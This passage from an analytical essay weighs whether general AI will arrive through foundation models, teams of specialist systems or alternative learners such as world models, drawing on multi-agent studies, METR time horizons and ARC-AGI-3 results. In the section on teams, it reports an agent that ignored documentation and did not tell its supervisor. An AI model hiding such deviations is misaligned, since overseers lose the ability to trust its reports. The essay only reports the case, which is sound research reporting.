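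Drexler could also reply that a single service may do both the understanding and the writing, because a service can have as much knowledge as its task requires. That would solve the problem with Ngo's essay, but such a service would no longer be a narrow specialist. The more integrated understanding a task requires, the more its service has to resemble a general model.

A commenter on Shah's post suggested a compromise in which several services, such as a translator and a spelling corrector, could share a language model and send their errors back to it in training, so that the whole network improved together. Shah broadly agreed, but expected the shared representation to become harder for people to interpret.

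### Teams against single agents

Later experiments with language models help show which tasks can be divided. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 paper by Mert Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, examines records of agents working in teams and identifies 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor design or instructions, failures between agents, and inadequate checking. In one example, an agent was told to log in with an email address. It read in the documentation that the system required a phone number, but tried the email address anyway and did not tell its supervisor. In another, a team wrote a chess program and checked that the code would run, but not that it followed the rules of chess.

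Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT measured the effects of teamwork more systematically in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025). They compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 configurations, using models from three companies. Teams and single agents had the same tools and token budget, so a team could not outperform a single agent just by using more computation.

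The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can look at revenue, costs and competitors separately, a team with an orchestrator scored 80.9% higher, in relative terms, than a single agent. On a planning task based on the game *Minecraft*, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Each action in that task changes which materials are available for the next, so the work has to happen in order. Messages between agents also used tokens that a single agent could use for planning.

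How the agents were organised also mattered. By Kim and colleagues' measure, agents that worked without consulting each other amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could score about 45% on a task. If that pattern holds, teams will be worthwhile on fewer tasks as individual models improve, though harder tasks may take their place.

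Some of the most impressive results for teams of agents came from comparisons that did not hold the amount of computing equal. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), Anthropic reported that a team led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's own test of research tasks. Its teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance on a public test of web research. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from doing more work, although dividing a search among several agents is a practical way to do that work in parallel.

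Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela removed this advantage in a 2026 study of questions that require several facts. When teams and single agents could use the same number of tokens for reasoning, the single agents did as well or better. Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. If X is everything in the documents, M is a message that an agent writes from them, and Y is the correct answer, then

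I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I(Y; M) is the amount of information that M contains about Y. A message cannot tell the next agent more about the answer than the documents could, and it may leave out something essential, such as the footnote about the warehouse. But the inequality concerns the information that is available, not how well a model uses it. A model that loses track of details in long documents may do better with a good summary, so Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive in such cases.

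Teams may benefit more when their members are different. Belova and colleagues cite MasRouter, which sends work to models of suitable sizes and achieved gains of 1.8% to 8.2% with less computation. They also cite improvements from debates in which models criticise each other's answers. But in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Hangfan Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that debate often did no better than having one model answer several times and taking the most common answer, even when the debate used more computation. Debates improved consistently when the participants were different models.

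Most of these experiments gave different roles to general language models with similar abilities, so they are better evidence about the drawbacks of dividing work than about the value of real specialists. A language model assigned to read documents adds little to an orchestrator that can read them itself, whereas AlphaFold would give the same team an ability that none of its language models has. Adding such a specialist may be worthwhile even if some information is lost between agents.

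## Could a collection of specialists do without a foundation model?

Under the component claim, AGI can be a collection of systems, but at least one of them must be a foundation model or derive from one. The main argument for this claim is that the orchestrator has to understand a request before it can divide it. If requests can come from any field, the orchestrator needs broad knowledge even when all the specialists are narrow. A practical reason to take the claim seriously is that most of the specialists in current proposals began as general models.

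### The routing argument

In the hospital dispute, a simple program could send the scan to one system and the contract to another, because the request mentions both. The difficult step is to recognise that how the contract applies depends on what a competent radiologist would have noticed, and to ask the scan system about that instead of its usual question. Any system that does this needs some knowledge of contracts, of radiology, and of how the two relate. Developers could add a specialist in medical liability, but the collection would then need a way to recognise liability disputes, and the next unfamiliar request would raise the same difficulty.

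The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar argument about the human mind in 1983. He called a mental system encapsulated if it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, he thought that perception might consist of encapsulated modules but that forming beliefs could not, because anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant. A fact about botany, for example, could in principle bear on a question in astronomy. People also judge a theory partly by how well it fits everything else they believe, which requires access to all of it. Fodor later argued that a mind made only of modules was incoherent, because each module depends on some process that is not modular.

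Peter Carruthers, who thinks the mind is modular throughout, answers Fodor by weakening the definition of a module, so that it may use some outside information but not all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves Fodor's argument against encapsulated modules intact. *On the input problem for massive modularity* (2004) denies that a wholly modular mind is incoherent. It accepts that Fodor has identified a real problem in practice, but holds that non-modular minds face it too. The same is true of machines, since a single large network can also overlook a footnote about the sale of a warehouse. Fodor's argument therefore does not prove that a collection of specialists needs a broad orchestrator, though a collection without one would have no single part able to connect any given pair of facts it contains.

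A more practical objection is that routing requires breadth but not much depth. A hospital receptionist can send patients to the right department without being able to treat any of them. Belova and colleagues rely on this when they use a small language model as the router. But a small model can still be broad, and they call theirs "general-purpose" and stress that routing is "not a static lookup table". Leitão Filho and colleagues, who defend extreme specialisation, also suggest using a general model as the router. Both proposals therefore still include a broad model.

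However, even if the routing argument is right that a collection of specialists needs a broad orchestrator, that orchestrator might learn in some other way than a foundation model does. The argument supports the component claim only if foundation models are the sole source of such breadth. They are the only good source at present, but that could change.

### Ways to avoid a broad orchestrator

The simplest alternative is to let users choose a specialist from a fixed menu, as people already do when they open Stockfish to analyse a chess game. This works as long as users know which system they need, because they interpret the problem themselves. A hospital manager with a menu of a hundred systems would still have to work out what to ask the one that reads scans.

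A trained classifier chooses the specialist automatically. Developers label past requests with the right specialist and train a network to predict the label. This could work well without any foundation model for routine requests, such as sorting a bank's messages among twenty departments. But a classifier can only choose from the labels it has learned, so it has no label for looms and cannot write a new question for the scan reader.

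Belova and colleagues suggest routing in stages, so that a question about diabetes goes first to medicine and then to a diabetes expert. This makes each choice easier. Three stages with ten options each can cover 1,000 specialists, and if each choice is correct 98% of the time, about 94% of requests will reach the right one. But if the first stage has to choose between medicine and law, the hospital dispute will reach only one of them, although it needs both.

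In a market, no single part has to know what every specialist can do, because each specialist decides whether to bid for a job. This works only if specialists can recognise which jobs are beyond them. Suppose that each of 100 specialists independently bids for 1% of the jobs outside its field. None of them can operate the loom, but the chance that at least one bids to do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 1,000 specialists, a false bid is practically certain. Buyers could check each bidder's record, but that is little help with a new kind of job. Someone also has to divide the hospital dispute into jobs before specialists can bid for them. A contractor that took on the whole dispute and hired the other specialists would be an orchestrator.

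Human dispatchers would be the most capable alternative because they already have the necessary breadth. If a collection received a million requests a day and passed 5% of them to people, who spent six minutes on each, the work would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people on eight-hour shifts. A large company could afford that, but people would be handling the requests that test general intelligence, so the machines alone would not amount to AGI.

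### What the specialists are made of

The 32-billion-parameter medical model that Belova and colleagues cite is called QwQ-Med-3. Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, explain that they built it from QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model. They fine-tuned it by low-rank adaptation, a method that leaves each table of parameters W unchanged and adds a small correction:

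W′ = W + B · A

Suppose W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers. At the rank of 16 that they used, B would have 16 columns and A would have 16 rows, so training would adjust only 160,000 numbers, or 0.64% as many. Their training took about 20 hours on eight processors.

Other general models produced the training material:

1. A program chose a path through a medical knowledge graph based on a database that experts had compiled.
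2. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned the path into a multiple-choice question, usually about a patient.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out the reasoning that led to the answer.
4. Gemini 2.0 Flash and another general model, Qwen 2.5-72B, checked the result, and the researchers kept only the questions that both approved.

QwQ-Med-3 is a fine-tuned version of one foundation model and a distillation of another. The knowledge graph is the main ingredient that did not depend on foundation models.

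The specialised training did improve performance. On ICD-Bench, a test that Dedhia and colleagues designed, QwQ-Med-3 beat the open models, including the one it came from, by 10% to 20%. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had supplied its worked reasoning, but QwQ-Med-3 could answer each question up to 16 times and submit its most common answer, while Gemini had one attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the test questions from the same graph as the training questions, although the researchers removed training questions that followed exactly the same path as a test question.

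Several other language models that Belova and colleagues cite have similar origins, while a few specialists started from nothing:

| System | Field | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-Med-3 | Medicine | QwQ-32B, a general model |
| Med-PaLM 2 | Medicine | PaLM 2, a general model |
| PMC-LLaMA | Medicine | LLaMA, a general model |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Formal mathematics | A small prover that works with DeepSeek-V3, a general model |
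| AlphaZero | Chess, Go and shogi | Random parameters and the rules of each game |
| AlphaGeometry | Plane geometry | Random parameters and computer-generated proofs |
| Mini-Enedina | Mechanical shafts | Random parameters and solutions from a physics program |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a small collection of models. DeepSeek-V3 divides a theorem into simpler statements, the prover proves each one, and the system combines the results into one proof. Even in a field as narrow as formal proof, the developers used a general model to coordinate the work.

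A specialist can also be derived from a foundation model without containing one. Belova and colleagues describe how researchers used common-sense knowledge extracted from GPT-3 to build a system a hundredth of the size. Their own tool for building knowledge graphs, GraphMERT, still needs a language model to combine the words it predicts into complete terms, though they hope to remove this dependence. They write that developers entering a new field would not begin by training a large general model, but this is true of their method only because someone else has already trained one. They also note that developers increasingly adapt existing models because this costs less than training from scratch. The origins of these specialists are therefore better evidence that starting from a foundation model saves money than that it is necessary.

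The systems trained from scratch are much narrower. AlphaZero can only play board games. Google DeepMind trained the language model in the original AlphaGeometry (2024) on 100 million computer-generated proofs, but the model cannot read a problem in English. Belova and colleagues acknowledge that many fields lack the exact targets and reliable checks that such successes depend on.

Mini-Enedina is a more interesting case because it handles some ordinary language without any broad training. Leitão Filho and colleagues trained it on 60,000 problems about shafts under load, written in Portuguese, with a vocabulary of only 8,012 tokens. It writes an analysis and a Python program to do the calculation. On new problems it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 93%, although much of its output is standard code that is easy to predict. The same program generated the training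 and test problems, and no engineer assessed the answers.

Mini-Enedina's range is tiny even within engineering. It can analyse a cylindrical shaft but not a plate or a shell. When Leitão Filho and colleagues asked it about history or literature, it repeated tokens instead of declining to answer. A person would notice the failure at once, but a market of such models would need a way to stop them from bidding for the wrong jobs. The researchers also didn't fine-tune a general model on the same problems for comparison, so nobody knows whether training from scratch made Mini-Enedina more accurate. Mini-Enedina did without a foundation model, but it learned from a program that could already solve the equations.

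Mini-Enedina and AlphaGeometry show that a language model can learn a narrow field without broad pre-training, but neither could act as an orchestrator or build a specialist for the loom. Drexler's automated development services would have to understand the mill's request, find suitable data and write the training code, and language models are currently the best candidates for that work. Even if a language model trained the loom specialist from scratch, the collection would still include that language model, so the component claim would hold for the collection as a whole.

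### The services view after language models

Drexler published his report on AI services in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published GPT-2. Many readers took it to mean that developers would train a separate system for each task, starting with the cheapest. By 2023, the rise of language models had led to a revised version of this view, in which many specialised services remain but most are adapted from a few foundation models.

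Adapting a foundation model to many tasks could cost far less than training a specialist for each. Suppose an economy has 1,000 tasks, and training a separate system from scratch for each costs $1 billion, or $1 trillion in total. If a foundation model costs $100 billion and developers can adapt it to each task for $10 million, the total is only $110 billion, and the foundation model pays for itself after about 100 tasks. These figures are invented, and the saving depends on how many tasks the model can be adapted to cheaply. Weather forecasting, for instance, might gain very little from a model trained on text.

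On the revised view, automation could arrive more suddenly than a task-by-task approach would suggest, because the main expense is training the underlying model, and adapting it to each task is then cheap. Only a few companies could afford that training. Specialised versions would still be used because they cost less to run, and a translation service doesn't need all the abilities of a chief executive. But specialists built from the same model may also share its faults, which would weaken the protection that Belova and colleagues expect from diversity.

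Drexler reviewed his report in 2023 and thought its general picture still fitted the facts, although the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one kind of model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers could adapt it to a particular role. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. He conceded that language models had considerably weakened, though not refuted, his argument that a single general system would be more complicated than a set of services.

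He now expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models. This agrees with the component claim but does not commit him to it in principle. He still expected services such as protein design and robot control to use a variety of network designs and training methods.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective by Drexler, calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity". It proposes that people direct highly capable AI through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. This is mainly a view about how to organise and control AI, and a company could follow it with either a hundred specialists or one foundation model in a hundred roles. The essay therefore gives little reason to think that a collection of specialists could do without a foundation model.

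### General models that call specialists as tools

A common arrangement today is a general model that uses specialists as tools. Developers give the model a description of each tool and its request format. When a biologist asks about a protein, the model can write a request containing its sequence. An ordinary program passes the request to AlphaFold and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then generates its next step. Belova and colleagues recommend this arrangement for work that language models do badly, such as predicting protein structures or forecasting prices. One of their examples is ChemCrow, a 2023 system that connected GPT-4 to a set of chemistry tools.

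The arrangement resembles Fodor's picture of the mind, in which narrow modules surround a central system that can draw on all of them. The general model contributes more to the system's breadth than any one tool does. Removing AlphaFold would cost the system one skill, but if the general model were removed, someone else would have to know when to use AlphaFold and what to do with the result, even though AlphaFold itself would work as well as before.

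Grogan describes a large language model as fundamentally a natural-language interface, and intelligence as increasingly a property of the whole system. This description partly fits these hybrids, since much of their skill comes from the tools. But "interface" understates the role of a model that decides what a problem requires, chooses a tool and judges whether the result makes sense, because those steps are a large part of the reasoning.

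Hybrids are consistent with the component claim, but they cannot prove it or the necessity claim, because other designs might also work. They are better evidence for the first-arrival claim, since developers are already building them.

Whether a need for specialist tools shows that scaling foundation models is not enough for AGI depends on what the tools are for. A model that uses AlphaFold as well as a biologist does is no less general for needing it, because AGI only has to match people, and no biologist can work out the shape of a large protein unaided. The case against sufficiency would be much stronger if, however far developers scaled the model, it still needed a separately trained specialist for each job that people can learn for themselves, such as operating the mill's new loom.

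## Could a different kind of general learner replace today's models?

Most prominent critics of large language models want a different kind of general learner, not a separate system for each field. This learner would acquire its skills from video, from its own actions or by searching for programs. Transformer reports that Yann LeCun said before he left Meta, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." His objection is to one kind of foundation model, and it does not support the case for a collection of specialist systems.

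LeCun also co-wrote a paper with Goldfeder and colleagues that argues for specialisation, but it recommends that a system first use self-supervised learning to gain "generic knowledge" and build a world model. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. The paper also rejects using one architecture for everything and expects fast adaptation to need several kinds of model.

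### Predicting what matters

A language model predicts the next token, and some video models predict the next frame pixel by pixel. LeCun thinks that predicting raw data wastes effort on details that nobody can predict. If a leaf in a video is equally likely to move one centimetre left or right, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is that it stays still, which never happens. A network that averages thousands of details this way produces a blurry image.

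LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. An encoder, E, turns each scene into a representation, and a predictor, P, tries to predict the next representation instead of the next image. In a simple version, training minimises

loss = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where x is the present scene, a is an action and y is the scene that follows. The encoder can lower the loss by leaving out the leaves and keeping the position of the car in front of the tree. It could also cheat by giving every scene the same representation, which would bring the loss to zero and teach it nothing. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that LeCun developed with Lucas Maes and others, prevents this with a second term in the loss that keeps the representations spread out. French Tech Journal describes it as the first JEPA to train stably from raw pixels with only two such terms.

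To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, tries many sequences of actions in the predictor, and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) works this way. Meta pre-trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. In Meta's tests, a robot using the system succeeded at picking up and placing objects it had not seen before 65% to 80% of the time.

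V-JEPA 2 meets the definition of a foundation model, since Meta trained it on broad data by self-supervision and then adapted it. LeWorldModel does not, since it has only about 15 million parameters and was trained on a few simple environments. The method can therefore produce either kind of system, but LeCun's plan for human-level AI needs one trained on broad data. He launched AMI Labs in Paris in January 2026 to build world models, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. Transformer reports that AMI Labs wants models that can predict the effects of actions in general. In theory, such models could plan a company's entry into a new market as well as the movement of an arm.

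### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data will not take AI much beyond what people already know. They propose agents that learn continually from their own actions over months or years, with rewards that come from the world rather than human judges. For the weaving mill's new loom, the reward could be the length of cloth produced without a fault.

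An agent cannot wait for the finished cloth to learn whether each adjustment was a good one. Temporal difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, solves this by comparing successive estimates. If V(s) is the total future reward that the agent expects in situation s, then after each step it changes the estimate to

V(s) + α · (r + γ · V(s′) − V(s))

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, γ discounts later rewards and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent expects 0.5, loosens the thread and gets no reward yet, but now expects 0.8. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the estimate for the earlier situation rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.72 − 0.5) = 0.522. The agent has learned something before any cloth appears.

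The drawback of learning from experience is the amount of practice it takes, as Waymo's 200 million miles show. A world model could reduce that amount by letting the agent try actions in simulation first, so the experience programme overlaps with LeCun's. Transformer notes that this has so far worked only for fairly short, specific tasks.

An agent that learned only from its own actions in one workplace would not be a foundation model. An agent with very varied experience is harder to classify. DeepMind's AdA (2023) started from random parameters and practised on a vast range of tasks in a simulated world, after which it could work out unfamiliar tasks there about as quickly as people did. Under the definition, training is only "generally" self-supervised, so someone could count AdA's experience as broad data, although it all came from one simulator and included no language. Silver and Sutton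 do not insist that agents start from nothing, and one of their main examples, AlphaProof, began with a pre-trained language model.

### Searching for programs

François Chollet proposes program search as an alternative. To solve an ARC puzzle, a system looks for a short program that turns every example input into its output, then runs that program on the new input. A correct program captures the rule exactly, and two or three examples may be enough to find it, while a neural network trained in the usual way needs far more.

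The difficulty is the number of candidate programs. With a library of 100 operations, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, four-step programs and 10¹⁶ eight-step programs. Chollet therefore wants to use a neural network to identify promising operations, much as AlphaZero uses one to identify promising moves. If the network narrowed each step to three options, only 3⁸ = 6,561 eight-step programs would remain.

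Whether such a system contains a foundation model depends on the network that guides the search. Developers could train that network only on puzzles and programs, but in 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, used GPT-4o. He had it write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and selected among those that worked on the examples. This method solved about half of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. When OpenAI's o3 did better later that year, Chollet suggested that the model was itself searching for programs, written as chains of reasoning in ordinary language. If he is right, reasoning models already do a form of program search.

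### Networks and symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks handle unfamiliar inputs badly because they do not represent rules. In 1998 he trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. People shown the same examples would copy 1111 as 1111, but the network output 1110, because a final 1 had never been correct in training. A symbolic program with the rule "output = input" would copy any number correctly.

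Marcus wants neurosymbolic systems, in which neural networks recognise patterns and symbolic programs apply rules to explicit facts. AlphaGeometry is a narrow example, and a language model that uses a Python program to do a calculation is a looser one. Marcus argued in 2025 that o3 and Grok 4 supported his case because they did better with such tools. The symbolic part of a neurosymbolic system is by definition not a foundation model. The neural part could be one, but Marcus's proposal does not require it.

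Of these critics, Marcus comes closest to recommending domain-specific systems. R&D World quotes him on AlphaFold 3: "It’s about as specialized as you can get, and it’s fantastic." He also said that AGI may not be the right goal at present. But this is advice about what to build now, and his longer-term proposal is a hybrid with broad knowledge of the world, which would be another general learner.

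### More research on top of scale

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped build AlexNet, divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer. He has not proposed a specific replacement for today's models.

His reason, given in a November 2025 interview, is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it, but is less promising in other work than a student who did well after 100 hours. A better learning method might fix this, and it could still use broad pre-training. Demis Hassabis similarly thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs.

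### Which claims the critics deny

All these critics deny the sufficiency claim, at least if scaling means making language models larger. Sutskever denies only that claim, while LeCun also expects language models to be the wrong base. But if LeCun built AGI on a network pre-trained on broad video, that network would be a foundation model. His system would then be consistent with the necessity and component claims, and if it were the first AGI, the first-arrival claim would be true.

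Silver and Sutton's programme could refute the component claim if it produced an agent that reached AGI by learning only from its own actions. An agent that started as a language model would be another example supporting the claim. Chollet's and Marcus's proposals could also refute it, but only if their neural parts had no broad pre-training. The necessity claim is harder to refute because developers would have to avoid foundation models at every stage. A critic of language models can therefore be right about their limits without giving any reason to expect AGI from domain-specific systems.

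### Do errors rule out long tasks?

LeCun has given a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail at long tasks, which Goldfeder and colleagues repeat from one of his 2024 lectures. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of an error-free answer is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

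This is the same arithmetic as for hand-offs between specialists, and it has the same weakness. It assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. Many wrong tokens, such as a clumsy word, do no harm. A model that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and try again. Reasoning models also recheck their own steps, although they miss some mistakes.

METR's measurements are a good test of whether errors make long tasks impossible. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have completed under timed conditions, and fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.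 A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so its May figure for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower bound and doesn't show how much further later models have gone.

LeCun's formula can use minutes of human work instead of tokens. A model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take people 3.5 minutes has a chance of failure per minute, e, of 18%. For a model three years later that succeeds half the time at 16-hour tasks, e is 0.07%, about 250 times lower. The formula sets no fixed limit on the length of tasks, because e depends on the model and has fallen quickly.

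But the shape of the formula may be roughly right. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found in 2025 that a constant chance of failure per minute fitted METR's earlier data well. If that pattern still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. LeCun's argument doesn't prove that language models cannot do long tasks, but it's a reasonable warning about relying on them to do such tasks unsupervised.

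### Can language models handle novelty?

Chollet long argued that language models mostly apply patterns from their training and cannot adapt to something new. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize organisation released in March 2026, tests this with 135 small games. The player gets no instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do, work out the goal and then reach it.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

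min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²)

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes 40 actions to finish a level that took the person 20 gets 25%, so trying everything at random earns very little. Later levels count for more. People had solved every game, while the best model at the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

A model's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that sends the model the game state and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model selects. Its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using them.

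| Model, 2026 | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compression |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.5, spring | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Scores in the Standard harness rose from 0.37% to 62.7% in about six months. The spring score comes from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, both GPT-5.6 Sol results from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the Astra scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports mixed the two harnesses, comparing Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Even with its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter,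 34 points more than in the Standard harness at the maximum setting.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October. For November, it lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list doesn't name the harness, but its 99.95% score for GPT-6 matches Astra's Provider Adapter result, so the later scores probably came from similar conditions.

The extra help from the Provider Adapter seems fair because it supplies memory, not a strategy for any game. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning puts the model at an unusual disadvantage. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are open to every user, but rules out software that contains knowledge of the benchmark. The distinction matters because gains from a hand-built harness may not carry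 over to new games. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Astra also learned the games with little practice. In the Provider Adapter at its maximum setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. People still cost far less. ARC Prize paid them about $13 per game attempted, whereas Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000.

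A stronger reason for doubt is that developers have known the format since the launch. They could have trained their models on similar games, and Chollet's own definition of intelligence requires adjusting for prior practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test predates Astra and cannot show what data Anthropic used.

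Smaller language models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3's interactive games. In ARC Prize's list, Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 88.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in October but only 0.17% on ARC-AGI-3, and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% and 5.8%. Models that solve static puzzles evidently do not always solve interactive ones. But the leading models' scores are high enough to refute the claim that language models inherently cannot cope with unfamiliar games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much real work. Running the mill's loom would be a harder test because cloth, thread and machinery do not always behave the same way.

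### What the alternatives had shown by late 2026

The ARC results are also awkward for the critics because the winning language models used some of the methods the critics recommend. Astra's notes, which ARC Prize describes as "compact symbolic world models", used shorthand for the objects in a game and the rules that governed them. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat, modelled the moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. Nobody had built a symbolic reasoner or a JEPA into the system for these games.

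Independent developers have also moved toward language models. In 2025 the company Tufa Labs won a preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 with a small network that learned from its own moves which actions would change the screen. A year later the company won the first milestone prize for open-source entries with a different system, which ARC Prize describes as a small language model that plays by writing and running Python. Program search had proved useful by then, but mostly when language models wrote the programs.

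World models have attracted the most money. IBM reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion and that World Labs, founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion. Google DeepMind, which also builds language models, has several world-model projects. The demonstrations are still modest. V-JEPA 2 could move objects on a table, and LeWorldModel's developers say it plans up to 48 times as fast as world models built on larger pre-trained networks. World models that plan in business or law are still only proposals. AMI Labs planned to spend its first year on fundamental research and expected industrial products to take years, according to *The Billion-Dollar Bet on 'World Models'*.

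Systems that learn from experience have a longer record. AlphaZero mastered board games, and AdA adapted within its simulator. Silver and Sutton's larger proposal, an agent that keeps learning for years across many kinds of real work, is still untested. No one has shown a neurosymbolic system with the broad knowledge Marcus wants, unless language models with programming tools count.

The critics' best remaining evidence comes from physical work. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports that in November 2026 the company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. After five practice runs per task, the models faced new room layouts and lighting. All nine navigated a warehouse perfectly, but none put any laundry into the washing machine,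 and they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts across all the tasks.

LeCun would expect a system trained on words to have this trouble with grasping, but some of the difficulty may come from the controls. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, the company Robocurve let GPT-6 Astra adjust movement speed and send several commands at once. The same model then stood three bottles upright in all 10 attempts, up from 5 out of 10, and its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Physical Intelligence's π0, which has a separate component for movement, had also folded laundry two years earlier. Artificial Analysis tested only language models, so its results do not show whether a JEPA would have done better with the washing machine.

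## Which route is likely to get there first?

World models and other alternatives to language models are still far behind on most kinds of work. A single foundation model that does everything and a collection of systems that includes a foundation model are more closely matched. Small specialised models are much cheaper to run, but that advantage matters less for reaching general capability first, and most of them get their skills from a general model that someone else paid to train.

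### The economic case for specialists

Calculators are cheap, so few people learn to multiply long numbers in their heads. Developers have a similar reason to connect a general model to the chess program Stockfish instead of training it to play equally well. Tomašev and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole economy, arguing that a leading model costs too much for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if leading models became much cheaper, a custom model might still cost slightly less. They therefore expect progress to come increasingly from better ways of sharing work among many specialised agents.

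Belcak and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia make a more detailed case in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They call a language model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. An agent often calls a language model for narrow, repetitive jobs, such as turning a request into a command in a fixed format. Belcak and colleagues report that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

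They also examined three open-source agents and estimated that small specialised models could reliably handle 40%, 60% and 70% of the agents' calls to large models. They based these estimates on their judgement of what each agent does and did not test them by replacing the calls.

Suppose a call to a large model costs 1 cent and a call to a small one costs 0.1 cents. If small models take 60% of the calls, the average cost falls by more than half, to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46 cents, but the large model accounts for 87% of the bill. Even if the small models were free, the average would still be 0.4 cents.

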